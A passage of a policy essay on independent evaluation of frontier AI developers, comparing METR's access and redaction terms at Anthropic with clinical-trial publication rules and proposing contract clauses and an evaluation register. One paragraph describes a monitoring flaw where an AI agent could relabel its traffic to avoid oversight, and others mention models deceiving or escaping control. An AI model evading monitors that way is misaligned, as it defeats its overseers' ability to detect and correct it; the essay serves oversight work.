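METR published a post on its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members received company equipment and a place to work. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic had no veto over their risk analyses.

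EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR described the right more broadly in its November publications, saying Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which could cover almost everything METR learned inside the company. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used the right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

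Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wanted to keep some information private. Some of what it knows about safety could help people misuse its models, and other information, such as details of its computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore planned to show this material to evaluators, who would give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

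Under this plan, the public has to trust the evaluator about anything the public cannot see. Anthropic accepted that this trust requires expertise and independence, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. By this standard, Accenture's independence is harder to establish than METR's, because Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR takes no payment.

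### Two reviews under different terms

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) and one on automated research and development (R&D). On the same day as the second review, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | Misalignment review | Automated R&D review | Research acceleration assessment |
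|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October | 5 November | 5 November |
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Extensive non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
| What METR disclosed about redactions | Anthropic made none | METR described all those important to its conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

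*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that METR had begun the first review before Anthropic announced the new access. The old terms therefore still applied, although the review came out five days after the announcement. METR did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text, but it did make minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to the company's feedback.

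Anthropic removed nothing when it could have blocked the whole review, but removed a great deal after it had given up the veto. The difference in access probably explains this better than the difference in contracts. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied on a single document, which Anthropic also published in redacted form, so they had less confidential information to reveal than a team with extensive internal data. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, because it also depends on how much confidential information the evaluator saw.

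A veto can make an author more cautious even if it is never used. Nothing in the review suggests that this one had that effect, and METR was at least able to tell readers that it existed.

METR used its greater freedom in November to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could have suppressed that opinion if it had held a veto, but the November terms allowed it to remove only the non-public evidence behind the opinion.

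### What readers could still learn

Anthropic removed much of that kind of evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment mattered because AI that speeds up AI research could make later models arrive sooner, leaving less time to find their dangers. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

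METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described the other important redactions where they occurred in the text. It warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. So readers could learn METR's conclusions and see roughly where the public evidence for them was incomplete.

Readers could not check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. This was a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. An honest summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but here another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Similarly, in the Synthroid dispute, other scientists could not properly debate whether patients could safely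 switch products until they had seen the hormone readings.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close to this standard, even though it left out the investigators' prompts and code. The November assessment was much further from it, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

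Cotra also argued that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose the friendlier evaluator without anyone noticing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

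Anthropic said it was redacting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic had found ways to make AI much better at research, its competitors could copy them from a detailed report. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, and publishing such methods would have worked against that aim.

The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. A person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap is usually smaller in a drug trial, where a company can keep its manufacturing process secret and still publish how many patients recovered. In an assessment of how AI speeds up research, the company may want to keep the result itself secret.

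Secrecy between developers also harms safety. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Redacting a useful monitoring method may therefore harm safety, even though keeping a research shortcut from competitors may help it. Anthropic's one-sentence explanation does not distinguish between these kinds of redaction.

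### Criticism of METR's independence

The more Anthropic redacts, the more readers must rely on METR, and some critics think METR is a poor choice for that role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges wrote in mid-September, after Amodei's promise but before the October terms, and argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

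The first charge draws on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

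METR's funding partly protects its independence. METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, so it does not depend on Anthropic for money, although it accepts free credits. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a favourable conclusion, but it does not remove any bias that comes from friendship.

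METR's record suggests that it does not simply endorse Anthropic. In March it published vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, and in November it questioned whether the company's models had already crossed a warning threshold. But METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, where it avoided comparisons that might have embarrassed a company. This record is consistent with an evaluator that reports its main conclusions honestly but softens its other findings.

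The charge about staffing is harder to assess. Six people with broad access can learn far more than reviewers who receive one document, but they cannot examine everything a large AI company does. METR must choose what to investigate, and readers have to trust that it chooses well.

The bank comparison in Amodei's essay is weakest on authority. Bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Reuters notes a related concern among experts that the companies choose their own reviewers.

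Dismissing METR after an unfavourable report would do Anthropic some harm, since METR could announce that it had lost access and the public might assume the worst. This deters Anthropic only if METR is free to make the announcement. In the spring pilot, METR had let companies leave without an announcement.

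## Which contract remedies carry over to AI evaluation

METR and Transluce won better publication terms in the autumn of 2026, but they negotiated separately, and Anthropic or OpenAI could offer the next evaluator worse terms. Clinical trial investigators had the same problem before journal editors and universities began to set common standards for contracts. Medicine has tried eight remedies that work either through the contract itself or through someone's refusal to deal with anyone who signs a bad contract.

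| Remedy in medicine | Verdict for AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| No veto for the sponsor | Carries over as it is |
| A fixed period for review | Carries over, but the period should be shorter |
| Removal of named kinds of information only | Needs a new rule for results that are themselves secret or dangerous |
| Disclosure of the sponsor's restrictions | Carries over, and matters more than in medicine |
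| Access to the underlying data | Needs safeguards for evidence that cannot leave the building |
| An exception for warnings | Needs different recipients |
| Legal backing from an institution | Needs a substitute |
| Journals refusing papers written under a veto | Does not fit |

AI evaluators have started to write common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist, which METR completed for its Frontier Risk Report. The letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed in September 2026 also came from the forum. Its more than 100 signatories included METR and Transluce staff, who would benefit from its terms, and many academics who would not. The same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*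 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared the options for almost every term in an evaluation agreement, but like AEF-1 and the letter, it does not bind developers.

### Vetoes and deadlines

The ban on vetoes carries over unchanged, because a developer, like the maker of Synthroid, can object in comments and doesn't need the power to stop the report.

The best argument for allowing a veto is that a developer can refuse to be evaluated. A drug company must run trials to get its product approved, but an AI developer can usually launch a model without outside evaluation, so strict terms might mean no evaluation at all. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings but still tell the public the purpose and dates of the evaluation. This is better than the silent exit that METR offered companies in the spring, since readers would at least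 know that a report was missing. But it is still a veto, and Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their recommendations. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted terms without a general veto, so they hardly need this concession. The clause might make sense for a first pilot with a developer that has never worked with an outside evaluator.

The journal editors suggested giving sponsors 30 to 60 days to review a paper, which is too long for AI evaluations. Between August 2024 and June 2026, METR evaluated a newer OpenAI model about every three months, so a 60-day review would take up most of the time before the next evaluation. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report one week, and two weeks should be enough for most reports. The evaluator must also be free to publish if the developer does not answer in time. Otherwise, the developer could delay publication by staying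 silent.

A weakness that attackers could use is a good reason for a longer delay. In the spring, METR found that some of Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An AI agent could have changed one setting to relabel its traffic and avoid that monitoring entirely. Anthropic needed time to repair the flaw before anyone described it in public, but perhaps not much. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company took less than 24 hours to fix another bug that METR had found.

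Delaying publication works for patents as well as repairs, because a drug company can let the whole paper appear once it has filed its application. A delay does little to protect a trade secret, which loses its value whenever a competitor reads it. AI developers rely heavily on trade secrets, so they will want to remove some passages permanently.

### When the result is the secret

Some trial contracts let the sponsor remove confidential information but exempt the study's results from removal. This exemption suits AI evaluation poorly, because an evaluator's result may itself be a trade secret or a working method for defeating a safeguard. Few developers would agree to exempt all results from redaction, and they would be right to refuse the exemption for dangerous methods.

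The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter, would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Dario Amodei's list of grounds for redaction, as Charnock and colleagues report it, includes anything "commercially sensitive". Almost any bad result is commercially sensitive, so this ground alone would let a developer remove nearly everything that matters. But Amodei adds that a developer should not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and OpenAI accepted a similar limit in its agreement with Apollo.

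That limit is hard to enforce because it depends on the developer's motive. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses a third of attacks. Publishing the figure would embarrass the developer and also encourage attackers, so if the developer redacts it, an outsider cannot tell why. A better rule would depend on what the developer removes. The developer could cut details whose publication would do a specific harm, but never the evaluator's conclusion about the risk. In this example, the evaluator would still report that the monitoring was too weak to rely on, even if the figure and the method of attack stayed private.

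Someone other than the developer should still read the findings that cannot be made public. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered reports. The developer and a body that oversees evaluators would receive everything, and a regulator or court would get full access when the developer had to correct something. Companies that use the model would receive the findings relevant to their own systems, without the developer's secrets. Standard-setters and policymakers would get anonymous results combined from many evaluations. The public would receive a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

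This plan gives the public too little information. A short statement would give outside scientists less than METR's November assessment of Anthropic did, even with its redactions. Giving the full results to an official body also does not ensure that they reach the people who need them, as the paroxetine case showed. Tiers are useful for the passages a developer has good reason to remove, but they should not determine how much of the rest becomes public.

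The parties will also disagree about what counts as a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes between evaluators and companies to a neutral arbiter whose decision is final and legally binding. If the dispute is about whether a technical finding is correct, a panel of other evaluators would give a second opinion, and the record would show any remaining disagreement. Kalkar and colleagues adapted the panel from a British arrangement that lets the financial regulator require an independent expert to review a firm.

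An arbiter would improve on Transluce's agreement, under which the final appeal goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two parties could name an arbiter in their contract without waiting for a law. The panel would be harder to staff. Kalkar and colleagues themselves worry that evaluators and developers' employees move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk, so the second opinion might come from the first evaluator's friends or rivals.

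### Telling readers what is missing

Journals ask authors to disclose a sponsor's restrictions, but many medical papers omit them. AI evaluation reports have often left out similar information. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only three gave details of how the evaluator was chosen, its conflicts of interest or the contract terms.

Any evaluation agreement could require a short redaction statement like those that open METR's recent reports, with little burden on the developer. Disclosing redactions matters more in AI than in medicine, because an AI developer may have good reason to remove much more than a drug sponsor does.

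The statement should also cover changes the evaluator made at the developer's request, as METR's October review of Anthropic's report did. The contract should expressly permit the statement, because an agreement whose terms are confidential might otherwise forbid it.

### Evidence that stays in the building

The editors' 2001 rule also encouraged investigators to insist on access to the full data. Dong and Olivieri were fortunate to have evidence they could publish once the legal threat receded, because Dong's team had run the whole trial and Olivieri had her patients' records and biopsies.

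An evaluator who works on a developer's laptop in the developer's office may leave without any of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend restrictions on offsite copies, which are sensible given what a thief could do with a model's training methods. But if the developer ends the work early, it also keeps the evidence. They also mention escrow for evaluators' notes, with a third party holding them under agreed conditions. An arbiter could then consult the notes in a dispute even after the evaluator had lost access.

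The evaluator also needs enough access. An earlier paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), found that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time. The later paper on embedded assessments recommends giving evaluators the access that the developer's own staff would have for the same work. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator.

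Even then, a developer has some ability to withhold inconvenient data. Kalkar and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside contractor for its data, failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely records about an algorithm. An auditor who can report only a pass or a fail might have to pass such an agency despite the missing records. If a missing record can prevent a favourable verdict, the developer has a reason to produce it.

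Access is especially important in AI evaluation because evaluators often have no accepted test to use. Dong could measure hormone levels and apply the FDA's criterion for bioequivalence. As Cotra points out, researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could study the same model in different ways and disagree, so a reader needs to know what each saw.

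### Warnings when nobody has consented

The University of Toronto's ban on clauses that prevent warnings protects patients, who have consented to a trial and can withdraw. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have given no such consent, and they may not even use the model. If it helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients there cannot protect themselves by closing an account.

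The absence of consent does not weaken the case for a warning, but it means the first warning should go to someone who can stop or repair the model. Olivieri could tell her patients about a risk without making it worse, whereas a public announcement that a model can break into a certain kind of network might attract people who want to use the model for that purpose.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting dangers first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body in exceptionally serious cases. They concede that developers may resist the last step while evaluations remain voluntary. Without that step, the developer would decide whether anyone outside the company heard about the danger, which is roughly the control Apotex wanted.

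The contract has to spell out this exception. Olivieri could point to a doctor's duty to patients and to a legal opinion that no contract could override it. An AI evaluator has no comparably established professional duty, so a court might be more willing to enforce a secrecy clause. The opinion's standard, a reasonable concern, is still a good one. It will produce some false alarms, and Olivieri's second warning may have been one, but a mistaken warning does much less harm if it goes to a regulator than if it goes to millions of users.

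### Small evaluators and the next model

A contractual right to publish is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to defend it. Dong withdrew her paper after losing her university's support. The UCSF investigators in the Remune dispute had their university's backing and published. Few AI evaluators have an institution as large as UCSF behind them. METR could pay for lawyers, but a smaller group might give in at the first legal threat.

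The closest substitute for a wealthy university's legal support is a safe harbour, a promise in the contract that the developer will not sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Companies already make similar promises to researchers who report flaws in their software. A safe harbour is better in one way, because it removes the main legal threat instead of funding a defence against it. But the developer could still claim that the evaluator had gone beyond the agreed scope, and the evaluator would need money to defend itself.

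A common fund could provide it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pool money for assessments, starting with the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but an industry-controlled fund could still favour evaluators who caused little trouble. The fund would need trustees from outside the industry and permission to spend money on legal defence.

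No fund or safe harbour guarantees an evaluator access to the next model. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 for not addressing the pressure this creates, which METR admitted had affected its work on the Hugging Face report. A contract can reduce the pressure by covering all the developer's major models for, say, two years. The developer would then have to break the contract to drop an evaluator after one bad report. The pressure would return as the two years ran out, but less often than if the evaluator needed a new invitation for each model.

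Evaluators have some bargaining power because there are few of them, and a developer that loses METR cannot easily find another group with the same reputation. The small number also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Goodfire, which assesses models at OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it, but would not disqualify the firm for that alone.

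AEF-1 could borrow from medicine here. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all its references were specific to AI. Its checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still allowed "No" as an answer. METR itself seems to have disclosed the job discussions, which the checklist did not require, but a less open evaluator could have stayed silent.

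Banning everyone with a past connection would leave too few experts. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they instead let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a former employee explain the developer's systems while others write the conclusions.

### No journal to refuse the report

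The editors' rule had some force because drug companies wanted their favourable trials published in leading journals. An AI evaluator usually publishes on its own website, and the developer can sell its model whether or not a journal accepts the report. If a machine-learning conference refused papers whose publication the developer had the right to veto, the refusal would mostly hurt the researchers.

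Evaluators could refuse to sign contracts that let developers veto publication, and the AI Evaluator Forum could make this a condition of membership. Because there are so few credible evaluators, a joint refusal might work better than it did for medical schools, which competed for trials. But a developer could hire a consulting firm outside the forum, as drug companies did when they moved trials from universities to contract research organisations.

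A customer's refusal to accept a report would hurt a developer more than a journal's. Developers want to cite outside evaluations as evidence that their models are safe, so a large buyer or an insurer could decline to count any report whose evaluator needed permission to publish. Like the journal editors' rule, this policy would have to be known before the developer and evaluator signed a contract, and it would be weak against a company that does not want the report to appear. No large buyer is known to have adopted such a policy, so it is only a suggestion.

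### A model clause

A clause that combined the remedies worth keeping might read as follows. The time limits are judgement calls.

1. The Evaluator decides what its report says and may publish it. The Developer may comment but may not prevent publication.
2. The Developer has 14 days to comment on a draft and request removals. If it does not reply, the Evaluator may publish. The Developer may take up to 30 more days to repair a security weakness that the report would expose.
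3. The Developer may request the removal only of trade secrets, personal or third-party confidential information, and details that would help someone cause serious harm. It must explain the harm for each passage. It may not remove the Evaluator's conclusions about risk.
4. An arbiter named in this agreement settles disputes over removals within 14 days. The arbiter may see the full report and holds a secure copy of the Evaluator's notes.
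5. The report must describe these terms and explain how removals, requested changes and missing access affected its conclusions.
6. The Evaluator may at any time warn the Developer's board or a public authority of a danger that it reasonably believes to be serious. If neither acts within seven days, it may warn people who could protect themselves, without giving details that would increase the danger.
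7. The Developer will not sue over good-faith work under this agreement. The agreement covers its major models for two years, with the access its own staff would have for the same work. If either side ends it early, both may say so publicly.

This clause would have helped Dong most. Boots could not have stopped the paper in January 1995, and JAMA would probably have printed it that month instead of in April 1997. The deadline might have saved even more time by limiting the earlier rounds of objections. Flint might have accepted such terms in 1988, since it expected the study to favour Synthroid. But UCSF's own rules already offered similar protection against vetoes and delay, so the clause would have worked only if someone at the university had refused to sign a contract without it.

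Olivieri would have gained less. The contract for her long-term trial probably contained no secrecy clause, but Apotex threatened her anyway. An express right to warn, adapted to include patients and their doctors, would have made those threats easier to ignore. Her lawyers might then have let her speak in May 1996 without waiting for Apotex. The clause would not have kept the trials going, because a sponsor must be able to stop a trial for a good reason, and Apotex later said it had one. Patients who were doing well on deferiprone would still have needed someone to negotiate a new supply.

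These remedies would probably have changed little in METR's October review, which Anthropic left intact despite its veto. In the spring, the last item would have let METR say whether a fifth company had taken part in the Frontier Risk Report and withdrawn, though fewer companies might have joined on those terms.

The November assessment is the hardest case. METR could already publish its main conclusions, but readers lacked the evidence. Anthropic said the evidence it removed from METR's report could help its competitors, so much of it would probably count as trade secrets under the third item. An arbiter might have restored some passages, or at least confirmed that the company's reasons were genuine. But if those reasons were good, most of the evidence would have stayed private, and readers would have had to trust the arbiter as well as METR.

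## Which registration and reporting rules carry over to AI evaluation

A fair publication clause does not help readers who never learn that an evaluation took place. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) described a safety test it had run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI gave Google the results in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The public knows about this test because AVERI and Google wanted to publicise the method behind it. A routine evaluation on the same terms could have left no public record, like GSK's unpublished paroxetine trials. Medicine responded to such gaps with public registration of trials, and later with laws on reporting results.

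### What a register entry would contain

An entry in a public register of AI evaluations might look like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Company A |
| Evaluator | Laboratory B |
| Model version | Internal version of 3 March, safeguards off |
| Question | Can the model break into a small company's network without human help? |
| Start date | 10 March |
| Access | Fifteen working days, with the model's raw reasoning |
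| Publication terms | Company A may comment and request removals but has no veto |
| Outcome | Testing finished 31 March; serious concern found; report due in May |

The start date of an AI evaluation is harder to define than that of a clinical trial, which begins when the first patient consents. Anyone with access to a model can run a test in an afternoon and repeat it the next day. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper cited by MINT Research, counted 27 private model variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If developers could choose which tests to register, they could try a test privately and register it only if it went well. A better start date is the day an outside evaluator first receives access under an evaluation agreement. This leaves out the developer's internal tests, but outsiders couldn't check a list of those anyway.

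The register should also accept model versions that the public will never use. Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine intermediate versions during training, because a tendency to deceive might appear in one of them and no longer be visible in the final version.

American law makes the sponsor responsible for a trial's registry entry by default. For AI, the evaluator would be a better choice, since it usually wants its work known and can file the entry without waiting for the developer. Someone independent of both would have to run the register, as the National Library of Medicine does for trials. One candidate is a network of government bodies that includes the EU's AI Office and the Singapore AI Safety Institute and already gives advice on reporting. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the network's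 Canadian member asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results.

### Ten evaluations and seven reports

Suppose outside evaluators begin ten evaluations of one developer's models in a year. Six go well for the developer and four find serious problems. The developer blocks three of the four unfavourable reports, so only seven are published. Someone who reads all seven finds one unfavourable result, or 14%, although the true share is 40%.

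Now suppose a register lists all ten evaluations. The reader still has seven reports, one of them unfavourable, but knows that three are missing. The share of unfavourable results is therefore between 10%, if all three missing results were favourable, and 40%, if all three were unfavourable.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If evaluators begin N evaluations and publish P of them, and U of the published ones are unfavourable, the share of unfavourable results lies between U/N and (U + N − P)/N. The width of that range is (N − P)/N, the share of evaluations that are unpublished. If two out of a hundred are unpublished, the range is only two percentage points wide.

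The register does not show where in the range the true value lies. A report may be missing because the developer blocked it, because testing is still under way, or because the evaluator ran out of staff. The outcome field should therefore give the reason. If it showed that the developer had refused consent three times, readers would have reason to suspect that the true value was near the upper end, though they would have no proof. A developer with nothing to hide would then want its favourable reports published, so that readers would not assume they were unfavourable.

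A count like this gives a small flaw the same weight as a serious danger. It is most useful for deciding how much to trust the published reports.

### Fixing the plan before the test

Clinical researchers are expected to name their outcomes in advance so that they cannot pick the flattering ones later. AI evaluators have the same temptation, and in safety tests they can also easily get a flattering result by testing carelessly. An AI developer usually wants the test to find no danger, whereas a drug company wants its trial to find a benefit, which a small or careless trial may miss. An evaluator that gives a model poor tools or only one attempt at each task may wrongly conclude that the model cannot break into a network. The plan should therefore specify the outcome, the result that would count as dangerous, and the minimum effort, including the tools and the number of attempts.

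*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires a developer's report to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for registering AI evaluations in advance. It compares AI developers' incentives to report good results with those that led drug companies to hide evidence of side effects. Its protocol has six phases. In the first three, the evaluator sets the goals, chooses the methods and analysis, and files the plan in a repository that records the date. The evaluator then collects the data, analyses them and writes a final report that explains every departure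 from the plan. The evaluator can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party.

Some AI evaluations closely resemble clinical trials, in that researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model and compare their performance on a task with that of people without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice of model, prompts and analysis gives researchers many hidden ways to affect the result. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed during the study. The medical rule carries over to these trials almost unchanged, because they have participants, a clear start and outcomes that researchers can specify.

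Advance plans remain useful even when models change rapidly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies the risk that someone using a language model for research will try different settings until one gives the desired answer. The researchers first tested 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their protocol, with rules for which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six models released later. An evaluator could similarly register one plan for a developer's next several models, which would also make the results easier to compare.

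Advance plans don't suit exploratory work well, because the evaluator follows up whatever looks odd. The METR employee who found holes in Anthropic's monitoring could not have named them beforehand. The lack of a plan matters less when the finding is a working attack, because others can repeat the attack, and it proves the weakness however many failed attempts came before it. The number and quality of the attempts matter much more when an evaluator reports finding nothing. For exploratory work, evaluators should therefore have to register the question, the access and the time allowed, but not a list of outcomes. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators record and justify changes to their plans, and report planned and exploratory findings separately.

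Outside evaluators often have little time for the planning that registration requires. *Reproducibility* (2025), which favours compulsory registration for AI research, concedes that it can make projects longer and more stressful. But Carro and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses advance registration to speed up its evaluations. An evaluator with a plan for one model can presumably adapt it for the next.

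Few people seem to register AI evaluations so far. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and its field for a link to an advance registration was empty for all of them. That count probably misses private plans, and it is weak evidence about evaluators such as METR, whose work goes well beyond benchmarks. Another reason to want a register is that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the survey, so readers could seldom compare a developer's figure with an outsider's.

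### Sealed and delayed entries

Publishing the plan for an AI evaluation can spoil the test, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because a sponsor's knowledge of the protocol does not change a patient's blood pressure. A detailed plan for attacking a safeguard could also help criminals.

AVERI's Gemini test offers one way to keep the questions from the developer. The questions and the model were both inside a protected part of Google's computing system, which ran code that both sides had approved. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The protection was incomplete because the parties could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the system was secure.

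A register could protect the plan with a sealed entry. Everyone would see that the evaluation existed, who was running it and when it began, while the register's operator kept the detailed plan private. An evaluator that did not trust the operator could instead publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically recover the plan from the hash, but changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash. When the evaluator releases the plan, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original. A project seeking donations on the funding site Manifund proposes a standard format for such commitments, though, according to its pitch, hardly anyone has adopted one.

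Each sealed plan needs its own public entry so that readers can see how many there were. With a hash alone, an evaluator could seal five plans and later reveal whichever suited the results.

Developers may also object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model, much as drug companies worried about revealing their research to competitors. The register could keep such an entry private until the model's release or for 90 days, whichever came first, but still count it in a public total. The limit needs to be firm, because an AI evaluation disclosed after a delay like the EU's old seven-year deferrals would be of only historical interest.

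### Deadlines and restrictive agreements

The one-year reporting deadline in American and European law is too long for AI evaluations. At the pace of METR's OpenAI evaluations, a result published after a year would describe a model about four evaluations out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A more useful deadline would be 30 days after testing ends for a brief statement of the outcome. The full report could follow once the developer had commented and fixed any dangerous weakness.

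A late result can still show whether a developer's models are getting safer or whether the developer tends to hold back bad news. But customers need to know whether a finding still applies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and that the conclusion be withdrawn automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The register could mark such findings as out of date.

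The American extension of the reporting deadline for unapproved products should not carry over to AI evaluation. An unreleased drug can harm only the people in its trials, but a developer may use an unreleased AI model throughout its business, and the model could escape the developer's control or attack other companies' systems.

The rule on restrictive agreements transfers more easily. American sponsors report these agreements only when they post their results, but an AI register could include a question about them at the start, with a few standard answers: the developer may comment, delay publication for a stated number of days, remove information or stop the report. Answering would take minutes and reveal nothing about the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let evaluators describe the publication terms.

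### Who must publish an outside evaluator's findings

Only one of the American laws in the table requires publication of an outside auditor's report, and it puts the developer in charge.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Publication of outside findings |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions |
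| California SB 53 | In force | No outside audit required |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; state criteria due by 2028 | State-approved verifiers report their methods, not their findings |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No outside audit required |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to developers that sign it | Covers evaluators' access, which does not itself require publication |
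| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Before Congress or in draft | Not settled |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow.

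The Act gives the auditor no right to publish. The developer may impose confidentiality and restrict the auditor's notes and copies. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted report, and the developer may make the same redactions even if they ask for access. The company and its auditor may therefore be the only ones who see the full text.

The audit is also narrower than METR's work, because it checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework. A developer could follow a weak framework and still pass. When a developer releases a new model, it must summarise its own risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require it to publish what those evaluators wrote.

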